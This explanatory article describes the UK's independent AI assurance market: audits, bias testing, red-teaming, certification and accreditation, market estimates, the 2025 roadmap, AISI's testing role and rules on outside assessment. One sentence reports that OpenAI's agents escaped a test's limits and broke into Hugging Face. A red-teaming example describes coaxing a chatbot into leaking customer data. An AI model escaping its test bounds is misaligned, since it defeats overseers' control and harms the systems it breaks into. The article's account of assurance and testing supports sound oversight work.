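# Independent AI assurance and red-teaming firms: their role in regulated deployments and how the UK organises them

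## What does an independent AI assurance firm do?

An independent AI assurance firm examines AI systems that other organisations build or use, and reports on whether they can be trusted. Clients hire these firms because a regulator, a customer or their own board wants more assurance than the supplier's word. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports that specialist firms in the UK get much of their business from financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. These industries were used to outside checks before they began using AI.

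The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process, product or organisation. In AI assurance, that something is trustworthiness. The term comes from accounting and was later adopted in cyber security and quality management. To measure the trustworthiness of software that sifts job applications, for example, an assessor gathers data on which candidates it passes and rejects, along with documents on how its makers designed it. The assessor then evaluates the data against a benchmark from a standard or a regulator's guidance and decides whether any gap between groups of candidates matters. Finally, the assessor has to communicate the findings in a report, a dashboard or sometimes a certificate.

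### Who does the checking

The developer, the deployer and an outside firm can each check the same system, but they start with different knowledge of it. The developer can look at the training data and the design. The deployer knows the setting, which matters because organisations may run the same system with different data, workflows and amounts of human oversight. Crick (2026) argues in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a prospective user therefore needs to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its result and how far the result applies elsewhere. For example, a clinic in Leeds would still need to check whether a vendor's accuracy figure from American hospital records holds in its own setting.

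The outside firm, or third-party assessor, has to ask the developer for information and learn about the setting where the deployer uses the system. But it offers distance from the product and, if the client has chosen well, expertise.

An assurance firm is a "third party" if it neither built nor uses the system it examines, whatever its main business. DSIT found that AI developers are the largest group of companies supplying assurance in the UK, and a developer testing its own system is not a third party. The terms for the work are also imprecise. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) uses "third-party AI assessment" for a range of arrangements in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify. A buyer learns more from asking what the firm will examine, what criteria it will use, and what it will deliver than from these labels.

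### The main services

| Service | What the assessor examines | Against what | What the client receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | Policies, roles and records around the AI | Law, the client's own policies or a management standard | A report on where the client falls short |
| Performance and bias testing | The system's outputs, and often its data | Accuracy targets, fairness measures and agreed thresholds | Measurements, with an interpretation |
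| Red-teaming | Behaviour under attack or careless use | Rules on what the system must never do | A record of failures and how to reproduce them |
| Certification | A management system, a product or a person | A published standard or scheme | A certificate with a stated scope |

An audit is a structured examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. In a governance audit, the criteria concern the organisation, and the assessor may never run the model. In one UK government example, a British manufacturer that uses AI in its processes and wants to sell abroad hires an outside firm to review how far its products and processes comply with its own policies and the law. The review gives the manufacturer a clearer understanding of its position in each market. The value of such an assessment depends on the criteria chosen. In another government example, a waste-collection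 company assesses the likely impact of a sorting system with a questionnaire adapted from a public toolkit. This may be useful, but because the company picked the questions, the answers are weaker evidence than an outsider's review against data protection law.

Performance tests and bias audits examine the AI system itself. In the government's worked example, a company has built software to sift job candidates. An outside auditor agrees the scope with staff, asks for data and access, and measures the outcomes. The auditor finds that the software favours candidates from a certain area, which matters because a home address can be a proxy for ethnicity, age or disability. Someone still has to choose a definition of fairness and decide how much bias is too much. The government observes that most bias audits keep to technical or statistical definitions of fairness.

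If the requirements are precise enough, a firm can use formal verification, which often means proving mathematically that software meets them. The government gives the hypothetical example of a bank that hires consultants to formally verify an updated mortgage-assessment model before using it. The proof covers only the written requirements.

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary or a careless user would, to find failures before others do. Testers might try to coax a bank's chatbot into revealing another customer's details. In an online survey of 1,347 British business leaders for DSIT, only 35% were familiar with red-teaming, compared with 98% for risk assessments and 94% for performance testing. The survey dates from 2024 or earlier, and familiarity has probably grown since.

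A certificate is a third party's written statement that the thing it assessed meets stated requirements. It is brief and meant to be shown to others, whereas red-team findings are detailed and often confidential. A certification scheme sets out how the assessor must carry out the checks, and the client must keep meeting the requirements for as long as the certificate lasts. Certification is one form of conformity assessment, a term that also covers testing and inspection.

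Firms rarely sell assessments alone. DSIT found that they also offered consulting, advice and training, alongside technical tools. Larger providers tended to audit a system's full life cycle and give tailored recommendations, while smaller ones tended to carry out hands-off governance audits. In the recruitment example, the auditor also helps the developers correct the bias it found. This is useful to the client, but if the same auditor returns the next year, it will be assessing some of its own work.

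### Who checks the assessor

Customers may reasonably ask why they should trust an assessor's conclusion. Established industries address this with a chain of separate organisations. Certification of an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, roles and processes for governing its AI, illustrates how these organisations relate to each other.

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, set the requirements for an AI management system in ISO/IEC 42001. A certification body audits the client against those requirements and issues a certificate if the client meets them. A national accreditation body then checks whether the certification body is competent, is impartial and follows the rules for its kind of work. In the UK, the accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which describes its role as being to "check the checkers". According to *Accreditation*,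 the Department for Business and Trade's guidance page for businesses, the law requires the government to monitor UKAS at regular intervals and UKAS to undergo regular peer evaluation.

Every link in the chain depends on the standard at the start. As the UK government puts it, "Without standards we have advice, not assurance." This also explains why certification tends to come late. Staff at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government unit then in charge of assurance policy, interviewed experts in fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (CDEI, 2023) reported that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature. AI standards were still developing when the government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in 2025. Some of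 what assurance firms sell lies outside the chain. UKAS cannot accredit what the government calls "assurance as a service", in which a professional services firm helps a client to build good practice.

### What "certified" and "accredited" tell a buyer

People often confuse certification with accreditation. A client that passes an audit holds certification. The assessor that did the audit may hold accreditation, which is formal recognition of its competence and impartiality. If that accreditation covers the activity, the client can speak of "accredited certification".

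Accreditation covers only the particular activity for which it was granted. UKAS's *Accreditation vs Certification* gives the example of a laboratory accredited to test saliva swabs for COVID-19 antigens. The laboratory cannot assume that its accreditation extends to other samples, or to other antigens in saliva. By the same logic, a body accredited to certify factories' quality management has not yet shown that it can judge how a bank governs its AI.

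Some certification bodies have no accreditation, and the Department for Business and Trade acknowledges concern in the industry that their number is rising. A body that falsely suggests it is accredited may commit an offence, but an unaccredited body can issue certificates without making that claim. Buyers therefore have to check whether the body that issued a certificate is accredited. For management systems, they can use CertCheck, a free UKAS database of more than 300,000 accredited certifications.

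The value of an accredited certificate depends on what it covers. UKAS distinguishes certificates for management systems, products and persons. ISO 9001, the quality standard, covers management systems and, as UKAS's leaflet *Accreditation vs Certification* (2020) points out, applies to any organisation, whatever it makes. ISO/IEC 42001 is the same kind of standard. A hospital that buys a triage tool from a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 learns that the company governs its AI in an orderly way, but not how often the tool misses a heart attack.

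In focus groups for Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), members of the public took "certified" to mean that an official body had checked and approved an AI system or product. Some thought "accreditation" meant the same thing, while others considered it jargon. Of the options they were shown, they least liked an AI product from "a certified AI company", because they assumed the company would be checking itself. The UK government's roadmap considers certifying individual practitioners, certifying the processes that assessors use, and accrediting assurance firms. It leaves the certification of AI products out of scope, so it would not provide the product mark that people have in mind.

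### Why anyone wants an outsider

The most obvious reason to use an independent firm is conflict of interest. A developer profits when its system passes. DSIT notes that it may also tolerate more risk than the people affected would, and so spend too little on checking. Another reason is that a thorough review can require lawyers, ethicists and social scientists as well as engineers, and a software company or hospital trust may not employ them all.

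Many buyers also lack an in-depth understanding of the AI systems they buy. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, most recently surveyed the industry's use of AI in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that respondents considered most important. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, drawing on a *Financial Times* story, reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that only 24% of the firms said they understood these bought-in systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. The percentages are rough because about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, and they reported on themselves. Any error probably makes the firms look better informed than they are, since few banks would understate their grasp of their own systems.

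An outside firm can close this gap only if the developer gives it access, a difficulty DSIT acknowledges. An independent assessor has better incentives than the developer but less information.

Public opinion gives the government a further reason to favour outsiders. Thinks Insight & Strategy ran focus groups for a unit within DSIT, with 35 people who each attended two online sessions a week apart. Participants cared as much about which organisation did the checking as about how it was done. They wanted a body with expertise and no stake in the product, and did not trust checks by developers alone, because developers want to make a profit. The term "trusted third party" did little to reassure them, because they could not tell whether it meant an independent body or just another business.

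The finding is plausible, but British policy relies on it heavily for such a small study. The government's 2025 roadmap repeats it as a fact about "the public", though discussion groups with 35 people can only show how people reason, not how common a view is. The researchers also tested each family of terms with a particular product, such as driverless cars or lesson planning, so some reactions to the terms were reactions to the product. What participants said they wanted also differed from what they did. They unlocked their phones with facial recognition without asking who had tested it, while many said that no certificate would get them into a driverless car until they had seen others use one safely.

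### What assurance cannot do

An assurance report provides evidence about a system, but somebody has to act on it before the system changes. In the recruitment example, the software keeps favouring the same neighbourhoods after the auditor finds the bias, until the developers change it. No single technique covers everything. A bias audit does not assess security, and a governance audit may not assess accuracy, so the UK government recommends combining several techniques and using more where the risk is higher.

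The evidence can also be poor. The World Privacy Forum, a research group that DSIT cites, found that 38% of the AI governance tools it assessed mentioned, recommended or built in problematic metrics that could lead to harm. Even a careful assessor will produce a misleading report if the metric is bad. The Center for Democracy and Technology argues that a badly designed assessment regime could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects the public.

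Hiring an assessor also does not transfer the client's legal duties to the assessor. UK data protection law places its obligations on the organisations that handle personal data, and a clean compliance audit does not remove them. The audit may help a client show that it took care, and the client may have a contractual claim against a careless auditor. But a job applicant who believes the sifting software discriminated against her would still bring her case against the employer.

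## How is AI assurance organised in the UK?

Private companies supply most AI assurance in the UK, and they need no licence to do so. A few public and professional bodies write standards for these companies, check some of them and are trying to turn their work into a recognised profession. The government has supported the market with research, meetings and a promise of £11 million. Its own testers, at the AI Security Institute (AISI), work outside the market and concentrate on the most advanced models.

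### The suppliers

In 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sorted AI assurance suppliers into four groups. It counted 84 specialised companies, which sell assurance as part of their core business; 225 AI developers; 182 diversified firms, which also sell other services; and 33 in-house adopters, which use AI and run their own assurance.

Advai and Holistic AI are specialist start-ups. Advai concentrates on red-teaming and assurance. David Sully co-founded it in 2020 after more than a decade of government work on defence and security, according to *One year on* (2026), a meeting notice from the technology trade association techUK. Holistic AI sells tools that help organisations govern the AI they use.

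A smaller set of firms evaluates frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) names Apollo Research and Faculty AI among the firms that have developed around AISI. These evaluators have few potential customers among developers because only a handful of companies build such models. Faculty also builds AI systems for clients, so whether it is a third party depends on the job.

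DSIT has no separate group for cybersecurity firms. These firms usually do penetration testing, in which a client pays them to try to break into its computer systems, and attacking an AI model is a natural extension of that work. A firm that does both would probably count as diversified. The large accounting and consulting firms probably would too, as would Synoptix, an engineering company that is developing an AI assurance service alongside its other work. Among the large firms, PwC has had a team that tests and validates AI for financial services.

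The British Standards Institution (BSI), the best-known British certification body, also sells a service called Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing. BSI examines a client's algorithms, models and data to check that a system performs as intended, and uses an international standard on bias to keep its measurements consistent.

In-house teams do some of the same work as independent assurance firms. According to *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, a page from BCS, the chartered institute for IT, no single regulatory requirement determines who in an organisation is responsible for AI assurance. In many organisations, the risk, technology, legal, compliance and audit departments share the responsibility.

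### How big is the market?

DSIT estimated the market in 2024 at 524 firms, 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they buy in. The economic analysis, by the consultancy Frontier Economics, covered commercial suppliers but not charities, universities or research institutes. It included AI developers, whose main business is building AI, so the total depends heavily on how much of their work the analysts counted as assurance.

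The 84 specialists contribute about £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion total, a little over a third. The UK government acknowledged in its 2025 roadmap that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market, so the total is a poor guide to how much independent checking happens.

The staffing estimate for the 215 diversified firms and in-house adopters also seems low, since this group ought to include the large accounting firms. Specialists and AI developers account for 96% of the workforce, which leaves about 500 people for the rest, or just over two each. Frontier Economics may have counted only people who work mainly on AI assurance, or missed teams that do it under another name. The location estimates are also imprecise, putting London's share of suppliers between 47% and 69%.

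The roadmap also gives two counts of firms, with 524 in the minister's foreword and 161 "UK-based assurance firms" in the introduction, which credits the same 2024 research. The government did not explain the difference. No combination of DSIT's four groups adds up to 161, so the smaller number must come from a different way of counting. It may leave out foreign companies that sell in the UK, since DSIT described the 524 as firms supplying assurance "in the UK" and did not say that all of them were based there. For jobs and value added, 524 is the number to use, because DSIT's estimates refer to those firms.

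The two official forecasts for 2035 conflict less than they appear to, because they rest on different assumptions:

| Forecast for 2035 | Assumption | Implied growth per year from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| £6.53 billion | The market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, and many barriers remain | About 18.5% |
| £18.8 billion | The UK overcomes the barriers to widespread AI adoption | About 30.5% |

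The higher forecast, £18.8 billion for 2035, depends mainly on how quickly British organisations adopt AI. DSIT describes assurance as a derivative product, meaning that demand for it follows demand for AI. If adoption is slow, the assurance industry could do everything the government asks and still fall well short of the forecast. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mistakenly give roughly the same figure for 2030.

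Some of DSIT's evidence for growth is weak. It cites an American prediction that the UK's AI market will exceed $1 trillion by 2035, alongside studies suggesting that the global AI industry might reach $184 billion in 2024. Its estimate of unmet demand for assurance, £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion, is too wide to plan around. The number of specialists is better evidence. It rose from 17 in a 2023 government study to 84 a year later, although a more thorough search may explain part of the increase.

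DSIT also found that, relative to the size of each country's economy, the UK market was larger than those of the US, Germany and France. BCS and techUK were still using the 2024 estimates in 2026.

### Who does what

Seven bodies appear repeatedly in British AI assurance policy. None of them supervises the whole market.

| Body | What it is | Its part in AI assurance |
|---|---|---|
| DSIT | The government department for technology until the reorganisation of July 2026 | Commissioned the market research, wrote the roadmap and convened the consortium |
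| AISI | A government research body | Tests advanced models and builds tools for testing them |
| UKAS | The national accreditation body | Checks that certification bodies and laboratories are competent and impartial |
| BSI | The national standards body, which also sells audits and certification | Helps to write standards and assesses clients |
| National Physical Laboratory (NPL) | The national measurement institute | Leads the Centre for AI Measurement |
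| BCS | The chartered institute for IT | Leads the consortium on the assurance profession |
| techUK | The technology industry's trade association | Leads the consortium's Industry Advisory Group |

NPL's Centre for AI Measurement addresses the difficulty of comparing assurance firms' reports. If two firms test the same customer-service chatbot for false answers and report error rates of 3% and 9%, but use different questions and scoring methods, the customer cannot tell which firm was more careful. techUK argues that without common benchmarks and metrics, buyers will struggle to verify assurance claims or compare providers. The Centre's task is to provide a basis in metrology, the science of measurement, and to help technical assurance tools reach the market faster.

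BSI has a greater potential conflict of interest because it helps to write standards, sells assessments that use them and has joined the group that will define what a competent assessor knows. It has relevant experience, and it would be odd to leave out the national standards body. But its smaller competitors have reason to watch whether the skills framework suits BSI's way of working.

### The 2025 roadmap

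The government's September 2025 roadmap identified four barriers facing the market, in quality, skills, information access and innovation, and proposed an action for each.

Customers have trouble judging the quality of assurance. Practitioners can already obtain certificates in AI assurance, but the government found it hard to tell how good these were, and none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. The government decided to start by building a profession, because it thought the market was too immature to benefit much yet from certifying assessors' processes or accrediting firms. A consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics and later work towards certifying or registering individuals. Auditors might come first, since auditing is one of the more mature parts of the market.

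Firms also struggle to find staff who combine knowledge of machine learning, law, governance and standards. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, found that auditors must judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Firms train their own auditors because the relevant courses are expensive and have little practical use. The government asked the consortium to set out the skills each role needs. DSIT would then review the available courses and decide whether to invest in more.

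Even skilled assessors need information that clients may not want to give them. A client may be protecting trade secrets, hurrying to deliver a product or unaware of the risks its system poses. It may also share more than the assessor needs, which can endanger privacy and security. The consortium's job is to map what information each type of assessment requires, as a basis for guidelines. The government said it would explore how to put the guidelines into practice, but did not commit to compelling disclosure.

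The government concluded that firms had little commercial incentive to invest in new methods and few places to do joint research. It promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, aimed at the risks of highly capable AI, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. The fund was much larger than DSIT's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which began in 2024 and awarded just over £500,000 to four teams developing bias audits for healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education.

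The four actions would mostly help suppliers. DSIT's research a year earlier had also found weak demand. Only 44% of the business leaders it surveyed felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI complied with UK regulations, and most users of assurance wanted it to protect their reputation. DSIT had planned an online platform to explain assurance to potential buyers. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, also concluded that various factors limit both supply and demand. A more credible profession might attract customers, but the roadmap does not require anyone to hire an assessor.

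### What the government has delivered

DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. Emma McGuigan chairs it, and Sharon Gunn, the chief executive of BCS, is vice-chair. The founding organisations are BCS, UKAS, BSI, NPL, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society. Two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and the computer scientist Wendy Hall, are also founding members.

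No specialist AI assurance company is a founding member. Industry takes part through the advisory group, which techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes as a link between companies that build assurance tools and buyers that use AI at scale. techUK also promised to represent companies that build AI. Advice from the companies that build AI on information access will be useful because they know what they can safely share, but they also have an interest in sharing less.

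BCS has divided the consortium's work into five workstreams, each with something to produce in its first year:

- **Skills and competencies:** a framework of the skills and knowledge that assurance professionals need, drawing on cybersecurity, data science and internal audit.
- **Code of ethics and registration:** a voluntary code covering behaviour, independence and accountability, with a process for registering the people who follow it.
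- **Information access:** a statement of what assessors need to see for different kinds of work.
- **Data standards and international interoperability:** recommendations on which data standards to adopt, and on how British professional standards can fit with those of other countries, including the EU and the US.
- **Building the profession:** recommendations on how to expand the industry, with a paper on future professionalisation. This group will also consider whether to certify practitioners or register them, and how to treat in-house staff.

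The code is voluntary, so without a public register, a hospital choosing between two assessors would have no simple way to find out which had signed up, or whether anyone had complained about either.

In the notice for its meeting on 28 September 2026, techUK described the code, the skills framework and the information map as underway. The consortium's first year runs until about June 2027, so this work is not late. techUK also wrote that the sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to set and uphold standards. Buyers in autumn 2026 were therefore in much the same position as those who read the roadmap a year earlier.

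The Innovation Fund has fallen behind schedule. The government had planned to take applications in spring 2026, but techUK's September programme still included a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". By then NPL had launched the Centre for AI Measurement, which techUK said would deliver on the fund's objectives. It is unclear whether the Centre will run the fund, spend part of it or only work towards the same objectives. Cavanaugh and Camilleri were still referring to an £11 million fund in November.

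About six weeks after the consortium started, Andy Burnham's government broke up the department that had convened it. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, moved AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI to the Cabinet Office. Much of the work on science and innovation went to the former Department for Business and Trade, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The announcement did not mention AI assurance policy.

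The new government nevertheless seems to have kept the roadmap's main project, the consortium. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who announced it, became Minister for Artificial Intelligence in both the Cabinet Office and the new business department, and now attends Cabinet. In September techUK described the consortium as moving "from ambition to delivery". However, assurance firms may need to find out which officials are now responsible for it.

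### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which calls itself a research organisation within government, does some of the same technical work as a commercial red-teaming firm, but for a different purpose. It tests leading models before release, works with developers to make those models safer, and informs British and allied policymakers about what the models can do. It also supports outside research with more than £15 million in grants.

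The AI Security Institute (AISI) focuses on the dangers posed by the most advanced AI. In *AI Security Institute* (2025), Parallel Parliament's record of a House of Lords question, the government's account of this work mentions cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. AISI's remit does not include checking whether a bank's chatbot misleads customers about mortgages, or whether a hospital's triage tool works on that hospital's patients. AISI might have tested the model underneath the chatbot, but the bank would still need someone to examine the chatbot itself.

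AISI collects evidence chiefly for the government, unlike commercial assessors, which act for clients. In November 2026, for example, it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the warning alongside the Prime Minister's call for an international agreement.

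AISI is not a regulator either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked about requiring independent assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan answered that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and that AISI's role is to build an evidence base and inform the government's decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

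Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. AISI also publishes Inspect, a free framework for running evaluations, which independent evaluators and several other countries' institutes use. This has helped the commercial market, because a new firm can build on Inspect instead of writing its own software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like AISI to do more for British assurance firms, which would require ministers to widen its remit.

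In autumn 2026 AISI temporarily lost its early access to new American models. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a summary of Politico's report in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

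A senior US official told Politico that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's record of testing models before release, unless American testers had gone first each time. There may also have been trouble before the request became public, because Kelly reported that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model.

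On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried Reuters' summary, said the companies and Trump's representatives had not immediately responded to requests for comment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but it was probably a little longer because the models had come out before the first report. Developers may again share models with AISI early, but they still do not have to.

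Parliament was already asking whether voluntary arrangements were enough when the dispute arose. In July OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the break-in on 4 September. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how confident the government was in developers' testing before release, and whether it was considering new statutory requirements.

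In 2024 DSIT expected binding requirements on the companies that build the most powerful systems, and a stronger role for AISI. The government's position has since changed. In December 2026 the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported his argument that companies in the US and China do most of the development, and that Britain could lose access to their technology if it made rules alone. The September dispute gives his argument some support, because a British law could not have overruled a request from the White House. The dispute also means that AISI's early access now depends on the goodwill of both the developers and the US government.

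## Where do UK rules call for an outside assessor when AI is deployed?

Most organisations that deploy AI in the UK have no legal duty to hire an outside assessor. The clearest exception is for makers of higher-risk medical devices, who need a certificate from an approved body before they can sell them. Regulators of finance, online platforms and personal data can order a company to pay for an independent report. The Bank of England expects large banks to validate their models independently, though a bank's own staff may do the work.

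| Strength of the rule | Legal basis | Who may do the work | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | An approved body | Software that looks for strokes on brain scans |
| Compulsory if a regulator orders it | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, section 166; Online Safety Act 2023, section 104; Data Protection Act 2018, as amended in 2025 | A person whom the regulator appoints or approves | A lender's credit-scoring model |
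| Expected, but may be internal | The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23 | Anyone competent who did not build the model | A bank's fraud detector |
| Voluntary | UK GDPR, Article 42; AI Cyber Security Code of Practice | An accredited certification body, or an independent security tester | Software that estimates a person's age from a photograph |

### No general AI law, and no date for one

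The UK has no general AI statute. Companies that deploy AI must follow data protection, equality and consumer law and the rules of their own sector, as Business Quarter noted in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Existing regulators enforce those laws.

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation, with stronger independent oversight and duties proportionate to each system's risks. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims. The committee also asked the government to explain how existing, proposed and new laws would work together.

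On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee of Commons select committee chairs that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He proposed four guardrails for the G20 to discuss. Under one of them, independent experts could check whether developers are managing the risks of their models (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*). Burnham suggested that these experts might work inside the AI labs, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The government hopes for an agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 and has set no timetable for a domestic AI bill. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, has also repeated his case against acting alone to the BBC.

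Nevertheless, on 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the government was considering how to use the regime in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against AI-driven cyber attacks and loss of control. The bill toughens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and managed IT providers. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, said that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), also published on 12 October, quoted his promise to "legislate wherever necessary".

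The government tabled an amendment a week later, but accounts of it differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described a measure to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) described a much wider power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and penalise them if they refuse. Smith argued that the bill could cover an AI developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model.

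The two accounts are compatible if the clause grants a broad power that ministers intend to use narrowly at first. Even on Smith's reading, the clause would let ministers require testing without obliging anyone to hire an outside firm to do it. The details would depend on regulations not yet written.

Smith also worried about access to models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Centre found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. This is some evidence that regulation can slow releases, but the UK had no AI statute, so other laws or commercial choices must explain its delays.

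The bill was still before Parliament at the end of November. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and on 30 November the Prime Minister's Office was promising to pass it.

Most of this argument concerns frontier developers and essential services. As of December 2026, it has done little to change the duties of a lender that uses AI to score loan applications or a clinic that buys software to read scans.

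### Medical devices: an approved body must check the higher-risk ones

Software is a medical device in UK law if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or monitoring disease. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 sort most devices into four classes of rising risk: I, IIa, IIb and III. For a Class I device, the manufacturer itself usually declares that the product meets the requirements, and registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). For a device in Class IIa or above, the manufacturer needs a certificate from an approved body, an organisation the MHRA has designated to issue them. Approved bodies are the British counterpart of the EU's notified bodies.

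Software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans and alerts a doctor would probably fall into Class IIa or above. The approved body would audit the manufacturer's quality management system and examine technical documents, including the clinical evidence that the software does what its maker claims. For the lower of these classes, it may examine only a sample of the manufacturer's products. It would then return for regular surveillance audits, and the manufacturer would have to tell it about substantial changes. The requirement to report changes is awkward for AI products because a company may want to retrain its model far more often than it would redesign a physical device such as a pacemaker.

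An AI scribe listens to a consultation and writes a summary for the patient's record. Whether an outside body must examine it depends on its medical device class. In 2025 NHS England advised that scribes which use generative AI to summarise consultations were likely to be medical devices and needed at least Class I status. A Class I scribe can reach a GP's surgery without any outside body having examined it, although a wrong drug name in a summary could hurt someone.

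The classification rules come from a 1993 EU directive, written when little medical software did anything like diagnosis. In 2022 the government said it intended to move some software into higher classes. That change would make outside assessment compulsory for more AI, whereas the 2025 assurance roadmap imposes no such requirement.

An assessor outside the UK can sometimes meet the requirements of British rules. Great Britain still accepts many devices with the EU's CE mark, so if a notified body in Germany has certified a product, the manufacturer may not need a second certificate from a UK approved body.

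The law requires the manufacturer to obtain the certificate from an outside assessor, who checks the product. The hospital that deploys the stroke software must separately assess the risks of using it with its own scanners, patients and night shifts, under an NHS clinical safety standard called DCB0160. A clinical safety officer, who must be a suitably qualified clinician, oversees that assessment. The officer may be a member of the hospital's staff, so the hospital does not need an outside assessor.

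This market is also hard for a new AI assurance firm to enter. The MHRA designates approved bodies only after examining their competence and independence, and established certification companies such as BSI do much of the work. A start-up can help a manufacturer prepare its evidence, or test the model under contract, but it cannot issue the certificate the manufacturer needs.

### Reports that a regulator can order

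Financial regulators have the best-established power to require an outside assessment. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and insurers, can require a report from a "skilled person". The regulator can appoint this person itself or tell the firm to appoint someone the regulator has nominated or approved. The firm pays either way. Large accounting firms, consultancies and law firms do much of this work, and the FCA keeps a panel of approved suppliers.

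Suppose the FCA suspects that a lender's AI model is turning down customers for poor reasons and the lender does not understand why. It could order a skilled person to review how the lender built or bought the model, how staff tested it, and how often they overrule it. The skilled person might need to rerun past applications through the model, compare outcomes between groups of customers, and interview the people responsible. The FCA would set the scope and receive the report.

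A lender that commissions its own audit can narrow the scope, choose a friendly auditor or suppress an unwelcome report. All three are difficult in a section 166 review because the regulator controls those parts of the arrangement, although the lender still pays the assessor and may hire the same firm for other work later.

Under the Act, anyone who provides services to the firm in relation to the matter under review must also give the skilled person any help they reasonably need, and the regulator can ask a court to enforce this. If the lender bought its model, the supplier is therefore legally required to cooperate. This duty would help any AI assessor get information. However, it is unclear whether it covers an American developer whose general-purpose model is two contracts away from the lender, and a British court order may be hard to enforce abroad.

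It is hard to find out how often these reviews have concerned AI. The FCA publishes counts by broad subject, such as financial crime or governance, and the reports are normally confidential. Other firms therefore learn little from a review that finds a badly tested model, unless the regulator includes the lesson in general guidance.

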